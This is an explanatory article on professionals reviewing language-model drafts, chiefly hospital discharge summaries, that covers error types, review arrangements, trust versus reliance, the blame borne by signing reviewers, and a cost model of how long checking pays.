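# Human review of language-model output in high-stakes professional work: time saved, errors caught and trust

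## What reviewing a language model's work involves

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from huge quantities of text and can then summarise, extract information and write on request. Hospitals, courts, audit firms and research groups increasingly use a draft-and-review workflow, in which the model produces a draft, an extraction (such as figures from a clinical trial) or a recommendation, and a professional checks, edits and approves it before anyone uses it. Engineers and regulators often call that professional the "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to several separate fields, including aviation, where the human has to prevent harm, and autonomous weapons, where the human has to authorise an action.

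Work is high-stakes here when a named professional answers for the result and an error in it harms someone who cannot easily detect it. A hospital discharge summary meets both conditions. It tells the patient and the family doctor about the diagnoses, test results and treatments from the hospital stay, and the plans for follow-up. Imperial College London points out that this information is scattered across notes, teams and systems. A missing diagnosis or an overlooked follow-up can leave a gap in care just as the patient goes home. The family doctor was not on the ward, and the patient may not know which tests the ward ran, so neither is well placed to notice a mistake in the summary, especially an omission.

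### One discharge summary, from ward notes to signature

April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, estimates that writing a discharge summary by hand takes her 15 to 30 minutes (Stanford University, *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, 2026). Stanford built a tool, MedAgentBrief, to write the first version. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The tool uses the admission note and the progress notes that staff write during the stay, a median of 12 per patient in the study's sample of 30. The model first writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the remaining notes in date order. For each one, a prompt instructs the model to add the important medical information to the draft and tag it with the note it came from. A final pass looks for claims that the notes do not support,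 and the tags become citations.

That final pass is an automated check, in which a rule, a program or a second model tests output before or during human review. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that contains no language model and tests a summary one proposition at a time. A hospital could use it to flag mismatched laboratory values, omitted conditions and missing treatments before the clinician signs.

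In Stanford's ten-week pilot in 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received the drafts by email every morning and could use or ignore them. At Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, the model drafts only the narrative section, according to the minutes of NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026). The doctor reads the clinical notes and the draft, edits the text, and writes the remaining parts without the model: medication changes, what staff told the patient, and "safety netting" (advice on when to seek help).

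Reviewers can edit a model's draft heavily, but drafts by humans need editing too. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that when physicians revised the hospital-course sections of 100 admissions towards a quality standard, they edited a mean of 31.5% of the model's versions and 44.8% of those by other physicians. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, followed 25 users at a Dutch hospital through nine weeks of routine use. The users copied the model's text in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could trace its words in only 29.1% of final letters. Users may have rewritten the copied text or deleted it, and the two percentages don't show how often each happened.

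The signature makes the draft an official document. *AgenticSum* (2026) cites an American hospital accreditation standard that requires the responsible practitioner to complete and authenticate the discharge summary, even if a trainee drafted it. Practitioners were therefore reviewing other people's drafts before language models existed, although a trainee, unlike a model, had probably met the patient. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, had assurances that human sign-off would be the final step in the Chelsea and Westminster tool. It still told Digital Health News that the speed of the rollout worried it (*Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*, 2026).

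Once signed, the summary goes into the patient's record and to the family doctor. What else the hospital keeps varies. A full audit trail would include the inputs, the model version, the sources, the automated checks, the human edits and the approvals. Some laws require parts of this, but the records kept in practice can be much less complete. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tools that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. It found that retention of the recording and transcript differs between products, with automatic deletion preferred where appropriate. Once both are deleted, nobody can compare the note with what the patient said.

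### Every output, flagged outputs, or a sample

With the discharge tools above, a person reviews every output before use. An organisation can instead run an automated check on every output and have people review only those it flags. Escalation means sending an output to a person because the check is not confident enough to accept it. Or the organisation can release finished work and have someone examine a sample afterwards.

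*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three similar arrangements, which it calls "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", and identifies their drawbacks. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and reviewers begin to rubber-stamp decisions as volume rises. Reviewing aggregate performance can handle high volume, but reviewers discover harm to an individual late.

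Reviewing flagged items includes checking false alarms, and their number is easy to calculate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example from software, where a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces one false alarm in 100 of them and 10,000 in a million. If people see only what the check flags, they never learn what it lets through, so Jarmak has them sample unflagged cases as well.

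There is some dispute over whether approving every output counts as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy in which a person whose approval the process needs is part of that process, while an overseer stands outside it and can stop or change what it produces. By this definition, a doctor who routinely signs each draft provides no oversight. That is probably too strict for discharge summaries, where the person who signs may also rewrite half the text. But a signature does not prove that anyone read the document. *LAAF* (2026) makes the same distinction between "ceremonial" and "substantive" review.

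Hospitals can combine these arrangements. At Chelsea and Westminster, doctors review every draft and staff audit summaries after discharge. NHS England also plans to keep auditing samples, with extra controls where review times or editing patterns suggest unsafe use. Software can extend grading from a sample to many more summaries. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, researchers trained models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, then applied them to 107,000 summaries and found trends that ordinary sampling could not detect.

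### Invented, wrong, misread and missing content

Invented content, which the literature calls hallucination or fabrication, has no basis in any source. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a test from the GPT-4 era, reviewers found that the model had added follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the original note. The model also filled in a redacted part of a note with "headache".

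A wrong value is an incorrect figure or grade given for a real item. One summary in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe". O'Kane and colleagues mention an orthodontic dictation in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day became at least ten minutes.

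In a misreading, the draft distorts the meaning of a passage that does exist in the source. In the emergency-department test, one summary gave the interim plan from a shift handover as the final plan, when the final plan was that the patient could safely go home. Grolleau and colleagues describe a draft that said a patient had started a blood thinner, when the patient had switched to it from another one. A reader of that draft wouldn't learn about the earlier treatment or the reason for the change.

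An omission is relevant content that the output leaves out. In the Stanford pilot, one summary correctly noted that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral drugs were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. As far as the account goes, the summary contained nothing false, but a family doctor could still have misunderstood what the oral drugs were for. A physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers later judged that it posed no risk.

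Researchers draw these boundaries differently. The study that reported the "severe" stenosis counts it as a hallucination, whereas *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* sorts errors into inaccuracies, omissions and fabrications. The unit of counting matters even more. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite published hallucination rates from 1–2% to 42%. The 42% is the share of summaries with at least one hallucinated statement, while the low figures are shares of sentences; O'Kane and colleagues give one of these as 1.47% of note sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, about 36% of 30-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

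A reviewer can look for invented content, wrong values and misread sources by checking each sentence of the draft against the sources, but this check won't reveal omissions. To find those, the reviewer must either know the case well enough to notice what is missing, or go back through the sources and decide whether each passage belonged in the summary.

A hospital cannot count on the reviewing doctor knowing the case. Liang found the Stanford drafts most useful for patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned an anaemia that mattered for later care, and she said the tool highlighted things she "wasn't fully aware of". If the draft had left out the anaemia, a doctor in her position might have had no reason to look for it.

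Checking a summary against its sources takes a lot of reading, even with software to help. Bedi and colleagues built a checker that flags unsupported sentences in a summary and, separately, source sentences that look important and missing. They tested it on hospital discharge records averaging about 358 source sentences, with a 15% limit on missed errors (defined somewhat differently for each kind). The checker flagged about 8 summary sentences per document as possibly unsupported. For omissions, it had to show the reviewer about 236 source sentences, roughly two-thirds of the record. The summaries came from Llama 3.3, an open model released in 2024. A better draft would leave less to find, but omissions would still take more work to check, because the records were ten times as long as their summaries. Most of what a summary leaves out is rightly absent, and someone has to judge which omissions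 are mistakes. Two clinicians who labelled omissions independently did not fully agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.85 for hospital-course summaries and 0.72 for notes from doctor–patient conversations.

### Time, remaining errors and trust

Studies of review measure three outcomes, and each has a version that is easy to collect and a version that is more informative.

Checking time is the time a reviewer spends reading and verifying the output, not including repairs. The workflow saves time only if checking and repair together take less time than writing from scratch. Reviewers' own estimates are easy to collect but can overstate the savings. Physicians in the Stanford pilot believed they were saving more than 10 minutes per summary, but according to the record system's logs, they saved three at most. The researchers' explanation is that revising a draft feels like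 less effort than writing one, which may be a real benefit, separate from any time saved.

Mistakes in a draft are easy to count, but only escaped errors, those that remain after review, reach the patient. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Omissions need a separate measure, completeness, which is the share of required items that are present. Studies of data extraction report it as sensitivity or recall. Calculating it requires first deciding what should be there. Grolleau and colleagues had senior physicians choose three key facts for each of 30 patients, then had ten language models vote on whether a summary contained each fact. Summaries that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote from a single prompt contained 48% of the facts, and the multi-step workflow raised this to 65%. Both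 figures are for drafts that no doctor had corrected.

An overall quality score can hide the fact that a summary is incomplete. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing which came from the model. The model's summaries matched the physicians' on correctness but scored lower on completeness and higher on conciseness. The median total score was the same for both.

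Trust can mean either stated trust or reliance, and the two are easily confused. Stated trust is how much confidence people say they have in the AI. Reliance is whether they accept, edit or reject its output. A doctor may have low stated trust but high reliance if she tells a survey that the drafts are unreliable and still signs nine out of ten unchanged at the end of a long shift.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed people at a Romanian hospital about their trust in AI-written clinical text, including whether it is factually accurate, and asked users what share of outputs they verified line by line. The 56 regular users reported verifying 70% on average, and those with higher trust reported verifying somewhat less (a correlation of −0.31). Actual checking could be lower, since these figures are self-reported. Factual errors concerned 73%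 of regular users and 77% of other respondents, so worry about errors evidently did not keep people from using the tools.

Reviewers are meant to rely on drafts that are correct, and overreliance means accepting output that is wrong. A high acceptance rate is therefore evidence of overreliance only if someone knows which drafts contained errors. A common explanation for overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. Automated checks can make such oversights more likely. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), which tests models as auditors of discharge summaries, warns that a gap the auditor misses could create false confidence in an incomplete document.

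## The main views of what human review achieves

Nearly everyone who debates draft-and-review workflows accepts that language models make mistakes. They disagree about what a professional's check adds and how much time and effort it takes. Five views are common, and more than one can be right because their holders have different tasks in mind.

### Checking is easier than producing

For many problems, it is much easier to recognise a correct answer than to find one. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints but checking a finished grid is trivial. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. Nobody can in practice recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. An unreliable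 model is therefore acceptable as long as its output is far easier to verify than to produce. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle and applies it even to research on making AI safe.

Lawyers who defend review argue that it adds little work. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) points out that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and court documents that partners drafted, so checking a model's draft replaces checking a junior's. The article also argues that even a draft of "60% quality" lets the lawyer start refining at once, and that editing and verifying it is faster than writing every word. Jeremy Kahn's *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (2025) reports such an arrangement, described by Chris Kercher, a litigator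 at Quinn Emanuel. Junior lawyers there used to spend days researching and writing memos. Now a model drafts the memos in a fraction of the time, and the juniors edit them, check the facts and remain responsible for the citations.

Review also has to make the result safe, and the argument that it does relies on reviewers having a motive to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because courts punish those who file invented citations, so skipping the check is worse for them than doing it. In medicine, the danger to patients provides the same motive. Slaw adds that people also misstate judgments and get sloppy when tired. To judge a reviewed draft fairly, one should therefore compare it with the memo a tired junior would have written.

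How easily a person can check a model's output depends on the task. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists code that a programmer can run, calculations, and web addresses that anyone can click as easy to verify. Clicking a web address is only a partial check, though, because it shows that the page exists, not that it supports the claim.

The time saved also depends on who is checking. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked Norwegian news organisations how much work the human check takes. At the daily Bergens Tidende, a model writes short versions of reporters' articles. The newspaper's development editor estimates that a reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check a short version, against three to five minutes to write one, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Nobody timed the work, and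 the newspaper helps to fund Trattner's research centre. Trattner attributes the quick checks to the reporter already knowing what a right answer looks like. A doctor who has looked after a patient for two weeks is in much the same position, but Liang at Stanford, who met some patients shortly before discharge, was not.

### Checking absorbs the saving

A reviewer who did not do the work has to reconstruct some of it before judging the draft. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes a "verification burden", the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that a person has partly delegated but is still responsible for. She compares the job to supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and gives few clues about where to look for mistakes.

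Much of the burden of checking comes from not knowing when to stop. Writers generally know when a piece is finished, or at least good enough, but checkers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take, so after one clean pass they can't tell whether to make another. When they do find an error, they have to correct it and then check the correction. And if the model is usually right, a long check may turn up nothing, which feels unproductive and makes it hard to stay vigilant. Feigh concludes that employers should assess the whole workflow, not just the speed of the first draft. If they hold workers accountable for the output, they must also give them the time, training and authority to verify it.

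Concern about the reviewer's authority predates language models. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, analysed a hypothetical "computer consultant" that gathers data through its user and offers a solution, which the user can accept or override. The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine, but Woods doubted that this power was real in practice and warned of a "responsibility/authority double-bind". Some users would find grounds to call the machine unreliable and reject everything, while others would never overrule it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility, but with the machine they keep the responsibility.

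Woods also explained why careful checking takes so much work. One plausible way to judge a machine's solution is to work out your own and compare the two, which means doing the job again. Woods quotes a complaint about circuit-design software that leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer doesn't know why the program placed the other parts where it did, and so "must rethink the entire problem from the beginning". Someone reviewing a language model's draft has one advantage over Woods's user, since they can change a sentence without rejecting the whole document, but they still have to work out why the sentence is there.

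Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, takes the argument furthest. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), he argues that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He reasons that lawyers owe the court honesty and must stand by everything they file, while the model cannot tell whether its facts are accurate. The word "correspondingly" is the weak point, because a lawyer's duties explain why the check has to be thorough but not why it should take about as long as the drafting would have. Slaw's article, a reply to Yuvaraj, criticises the paper for containing no time measurements.

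A reader with more than 30 years in legal practice commented on that article, giving a reason why a model's draft can take longer to check than an ordinary one. A lawyer looking for an invented case may search for quite a while before being sure that it doesn't exist, a problem that case citations in a textbook don't cause. The reader thought that checking for omissions was as much a part of the burden as checking what was on the page.

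Economists tend to think that the benefit of AI depends on how easily someone can tell that its work is correct. Frey, in *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, expects AI to speed up work where errors have minor consequences and outputs are easy to test. Where mistakes are serious and correctness is hard to observe, the effort of checking can outweigh the benefit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which MIT Sloan summarises, adds that software already produces more code than any individual can realistically audit, and that the code often ships anyway.

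The burden of checking may also fall on someone else. This is the central point of *AI Debt*, which compares unchecked AI output to a loan that one person takes out and another often repays. A junior who drafts a report in ten minutes has saved time, even if a senior colleague then spends the afternoon checking it. If the organisation counts only the junior's hours, it will wrongly record an overall time saving.

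### The signature moves the blame

Feigh and Yuvaraj describe how much effort it takes to check output properly. A harsher view is that reviewers mostly cannot check it properly, and that they are still required to sign off because their signature is useful to other people.

Governments that use algorithms to make decisions often require a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that these policies assume people can do this without examining whether they can. If they cannot, he argues, the policies do harm. They give agencies false confidence in tools they might otherwise have rejected, and when a decision goes wrong, front-line staff are blamed instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that sold it. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that the proposed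 oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Workload and lack of knowledge both make review difficult. Green said that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Hindi (2025) reported in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that people who have no mental model of a sound answer cannot meaningfully judge whether an output is strong or weak, and may not even recognise that something has gone wrong. More time would do little for these reviewers, though it would help those who are overworked.

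Elish (2019) gave the result its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The automated system received the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. Operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and news coverage blamed human error. Elish's other main case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. American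 aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, but software now does most of the flying, so pilots get much less of the practice they need for an emergency.

Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. So operators seem most likely to be blamed when they had some sign of trouble but too little information or power to deal with it. By that reasoning, doctors become easier to blame when a hospital gives them a link to every source note but no time to open the links.

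Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard apply the argument to clinical documents in *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content*, a perspective article in *NEJM AI*. According to a post that OncoDaily reproduced, the article argues that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard for AI in healthcare. It says that reviewing puts a mental load on clinicians while accountability shifts towards them. It proposes more usable tools and shared responsibility, so that clinicians don't have to assure the quality of the text alone.

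This view conflicts with the optimists' claim about penalties. If fear of sanctions makes lawyers check, then review works because one person is answerable for errors. But if that person can't find the error, the sanction only determines who is punished for it. Which is true may well depend on the kind of error. A lawyer can look up a cited case, and the threat of a fine is a good reason to do so, but it won't help a doctor notice that a diagnosis is missing if the doctor never knew about it.

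### Machines should check first

If people tire and don't know when to stop, an organisation can give the routine checking to software. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a strict version of this for law, under the slogan "LLM proposes, verifier disposes". The model can generate text probabilistically, but a deterministic program, which always gives the same verdict on the same input, must verify it. Nothing that fails gets into the final output. The idea comes from mathematics, where a model can propose a proof and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. The legal version checks legal claims instead of mathematical statements and uses specialised formal languages instead of logic. The checker's verdicts can also be used to train the next model.

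Matthias Fahn and Jin Li reach a similar position by looking at how work is organised. They argue that reviewing code line by line made sense when people wrote it at human speed, but doesn't scale to the amount of code models produce. Good software teams have responded by moving verification earlier, into specifications, constraints and tests, which makes "defining what counts as correct" the scarce skill. Fahn and Li don't expect this to work where nobody can formally specify a good answer. In those cases, they want firms to make the work of human verification visible and reward people who catch subtle errors.

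A milder version is already in use at VG, Norway's largest newspaper. According to Trattner, one model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist still checks every suggestion that gets through. Trattner says the order puts the cheapest checker first and the people responsible for the story last.

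At VG, a journalist may still catch bad output that the second model passes. In a true exceptions-only system, people review only the output that the check flags. This saves far more human time, but its reliability depends on how often unflagged output contains errors.

Such a check can also test only what someone has specified. Proof checkers work because mathematicians can state exactly what a valid proof is, but nobody has a comparable definition of a discharge summary that includes everything the family doctor needs to know.

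### Better models need less editing

The views so far assume that a competent human check improves the output if someone actually carries it out. This becomes doubtful once the model is better at the task than the reviewer. Kahn disputes the common belief that a "centaur", a person and an AI working together, outperforms either one alone. Kahn writes that in many areas the AI produces the best results on its own. Woods had warned in 1985 that a badly designed combination of human and machine might perform worse than the machine by itself.

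A simple calculation shows how a better model could turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one. Reviewers correct some wrong statements, but they also spoil some right ones. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 1,000 statements, of which 100 are wrong, and that the reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones. Review then removes 50 errors and adds 18. Now suppose that a better model gets only 10 statements wrong. The same reviewer removes 5 errors and adds about 20. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

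(share of wrong statements corrected) × (error rate) > (share of right statements spoiled) × (1 − error rate).

For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is just under 4%. The resulting advice is for people to put their effort into choosing the model, setting the task and examining samples of finished work instead of reviewing each draft.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's habits stay the same, but they might change. Woods describes filtering a machine's output in terms of how well a person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and how much evidence they require before accepting or rejecting one. A sensible reviewer of a better model would require stronger evidence before changing anything, and so would spoil fewer good statements. The calculation also counts every error equally, though removing five dangerous errors may be worth introducing twenty clumsy rewordings.

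Kercher finds that the most senior lawyers often get the most out of AI, because they can quickly judge whether an argument is sound. Kahn accepts that a human and an AI together can do better than either alone, depending on how their interaction is designed, including which of them goes first. Woods pointed out that filtering a machine's output takes expertise, which people may not develop or keep if the machine does the work that would have taught them.

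Even if unedited drafts were better on average, an organisation might still want a named person to approve them. Elish, who objects to misplaced blame, still thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold machines to account in the same way. That is a reason to make someone answerable for the text, but it doesn't follow that this person should rewrite it.

### Do visible sources justify trust, or just increase it?

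Across all five views, there is a separate dispute about whether source links, explanations and audit trails give professionals good reason to trust a draft.

Those in favour begin with the fact that the models are opaque. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, argues that a lawyer using a "black box" knows only the question and the answer. Since the model cannot verify its facts, "we need to see its working". *Closing the Loop* also treats the lack of auditable reasoning as a central defect of current legal AI. Lawyers Weekly's *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden* (2026), a sponsored opinion piece, argues that vendors should be responsible for making the work practical to verify, while lawyers remain accountable for what they use.

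The best argument for links is that they let a reviewer check a sentence by reading one passage instead of searching a hundred notes for its basis. The reviewer can see at once if the passage doesn't support the claim. A stored record could also protect reviewers from becoming Elish's crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. If the record shows that a doctor had 40 seconds per summary, an inquiry has a reason to look at whoever set the schedule.

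Sceptics reply that this describes what a diligent reader could do. Woods observed that designers of early advice systems concentrated on features to help users accept the machine's solution, and that the "explanation" was usually a justification of the answer the machine had already given. Green warns that explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm's advice even when the advice is wrong. Links could easily have the same effect. A paragraph with a citation after every sentence looks carefully done, and a busy reader may trust it for that reason without opening any of the links. Links also don't help readers notice what the text has left out.

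Both sides expect professionals to express more confidence in a draft with sources than in one without, so a survey of stated trust wouldn't favor either view. Evidence about reliance would distinguish them by showing whether people with links accept fewer wrong statements and whether they still accept the right ones.

### The factual questions

The disagreement is partly moral, because experiments can't show whether the doctor, the hospital or the vendor ought to be held responsible for an error. But the views also lead to conflicting predictions that researchers can test.

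- Do checking and repair together take less time than writing from scratch, particularly for a reviewer who did not do the underlying work? A short review time can't answer this by itself, because an easy check and a skipped check are both quick.
- What share of the mistakes in a draft do reviewers find, and do they find omissions as often as invented content? If they miss many, does giving them more time help?
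- When an automated check passes an output, how often is the output wrong, and would a person have caught the error?
- Do professionals open source links and consult audit trails, and does this change what they accept or only what they say about their trust?
- With the strongest models, do reviewers still remove more errors than they introduce?

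## When checking is cheaper than doing the work

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) distinguishes an easy check from a skipped one with a hypothetical example. Two analysts use the same model to draft a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves another 28 minutes but leaves two wrong figures in the brief, so skipping the check was worthwhile only if those errors later take up less than 28 minutes of everyone's time combined.

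### Counting minutes and errors together

Lijo, an independent researcher, proposes that studies measure both. One group does a set of tasks with AI and another does the same kind of tasks without it, and the clock runs until each person hands over a finished document. Someone who doesn't know which group a document came from then audits it for errors. This gives two numbers:

time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

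excess escaped errors = (share of documents with an error, with AI) − (share with an error, without AI)

The subtraction in the second formula matters because people working alone make mistakes too. If AI helps them catch their own mistakes, the result is negative.

If AI saves time without adding errors, the decision is easy, and it is equally easy if AI does the reverse. The difficult cases are those where AI saves time but lets more errors through. Lijo doesn't put a price on an error, since a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. Instead, he calculates the price at which the decision flips:

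break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ excess escaped errors per task

Suppose that AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes and adds three errors, which is 1,800 ÷ 3 = 600 minutes saved per extra error. The tool is worth using as long as an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with on average. Health economists use the same kind of ratio when they compare a treatment's extra cost with the extra health it brings.

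Time saved means little until it is weighed against any extra errors. Stanford's physicians saved at most three minutes per discharge summary. If their reviewed summaries contained one extra error per hundred, the time saved would be at most 300 minutes for each extra error. Handling a phone call from the family doctor would take much less time than that, while a readmission would take much more. Some harms to patients can't be measured in minutes, but the calculation makes clear what a hospital would have to believe about its errors to count the review as a net saving.

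In an experiment with GPT-4, a model from 2023, researchers gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that they had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. By Lijo's calculation, using the model made sense only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which is little more than the whole task took by hand. Consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview were slower and more often right than those with it, and their break-even time was 49 minutes.

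### How long should a reviewer check?

Lijo also works out how much checking is worth doing, using a theory of search that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. The calculation needs three numbers, and Lijo's example uses these:

- If a draft contains an error, a reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to find it.
- An error that the reviewer finds takes 10 minutes to repair.
- An error that escapes costs 600 minutes later, often to somebody else.

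The theory assumes that each minute of checking is equally likely to reveal an error that has not yet been found. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/5), where e is about 2.718. Five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%, so each extra minute finds fewer than the one before.

Finding an error saves 590 minutes, the 600 it would have cost later minus the 10 for repair. If the share of drafts with an error is q, the first minute of checking has a chance of about q/5 of finding one, and so saves q/5 × 590 minutes on average. That is more than the minute it takes only if q is greater than 5/590, or about 0.85%. In general,

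error rate below which checking does not pay = average search time ÷ (later cost − repair cost)

The same reasoning determines when to stop. As the reviewer searches without success, the chance that the draft contained an error and still does keeps falling. Once it reaches 0.85%, another minute costs more than it saves. The best checking time is therefore

average search time × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

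where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies these formulas to a model that makes an error in 10% of drafts and a better one that makes an error in 1%. The costs cover checking, repair and later damage, but not the time spent prompting the model or waiting for it.

| | 10% of drafts wrong | 1% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Share of errors found | 92% | 15% |
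| Errors that escape, per 100 drafts | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average cost per draft with the best check | 18.3 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Average cost per draft with no check | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |

In the third row, the better model makes a tenth as many errors, but the reviewer misses the same number, because a sensible reviewer checks its drafts for less than a minute and finds few of the errors. A better model therefore saves time, but the finished work is no more accurate until the model's error rate falls below the threshold where checking stops being worthwhile. With 1% of drafts wrong, checking is already close to pointless, since it lowers the average loss only from 6 minutes to 5.9.

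Easier checking is one of two things other than the model that reduce escaped errors in this calculation. If a reviewer could find an error in 2.5 minutes on average instead of 5, the threshold would halve, and so would the number of errors that escape. For the 10% model, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to about 8. This is the theoretical case for giving reviewers links to sources, provided the links speed up the search.

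The decision to check also depends on how much of the lost time the reviewer takes into account. If an error would lose 60 minutes, the threshold for checking is 10%, so a reviewer would have no reason to check even the worse model's drafts. The same is true if the error would lose 600 minutes but the reviewer expects to bear only 60 of them. A junior who leaves a senior colleague to fix the error is in that position. Skipping the check can be rational for the junior even though the organisation loses time by it.

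### Why overtrust looks faster

Reviewers do not know the true error rate, so they act on their estimate of it. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 1% are. The reviewer then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Measured time falls by about 12 minutes per draft, including the time not spent on repairs. But about 8.5 drafts per hundred go out with an error instead of 0.85, which adds 46 minutes per draft later on. The net loss is about 33.5 minutes per draft.

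A manager who looks only at the clock would conclude that the overtrusting reviewer is the more productive one.

Overestimating the error rate wastes less time than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes that drafts are wrong ten times as often as they are wastes only about 7 minutes per draft on unnecessary checking, after allowing for the extra errors it catches. An extra minute of checking can waste at most a minute, while an error loses ten hours. This is a good reason to keep checking a new model's drafts until there is evidence about its error rate. Showing that the rate is below a threshold of 0.85% would take hundreds of clean audits.

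The result about overtrust holds more generally than the constant escape rate. Lijo proves that overtrust leads to less checking and at least as many escaped errors, whatever the relationship between checking time and detection. The proof assumes that the reviewer weighs the effort of checking against the harm from errors, but not that search follows Koopman's formula. The constant escape rate does depend on that formula, and when Lijo tried other patterns of detection, the rate changed as the model improved. It also changes if the reviewer stops at the first error found instead of reading for a fixed time. Then 0.60% of drafts still contain an error after review when 30% had one before, and 0.84% when 2% did, so the rate rises slightly as the model improves.

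The calculation also assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that reviewers never "correct" something that was right. The first assumption is false for discharge summaries, and the other two probably are as well. Omissions are a more serious problem. The share that a reviewer finds levels off early unless the reviewer goes back to the sources, which takes far longer than five minutes.

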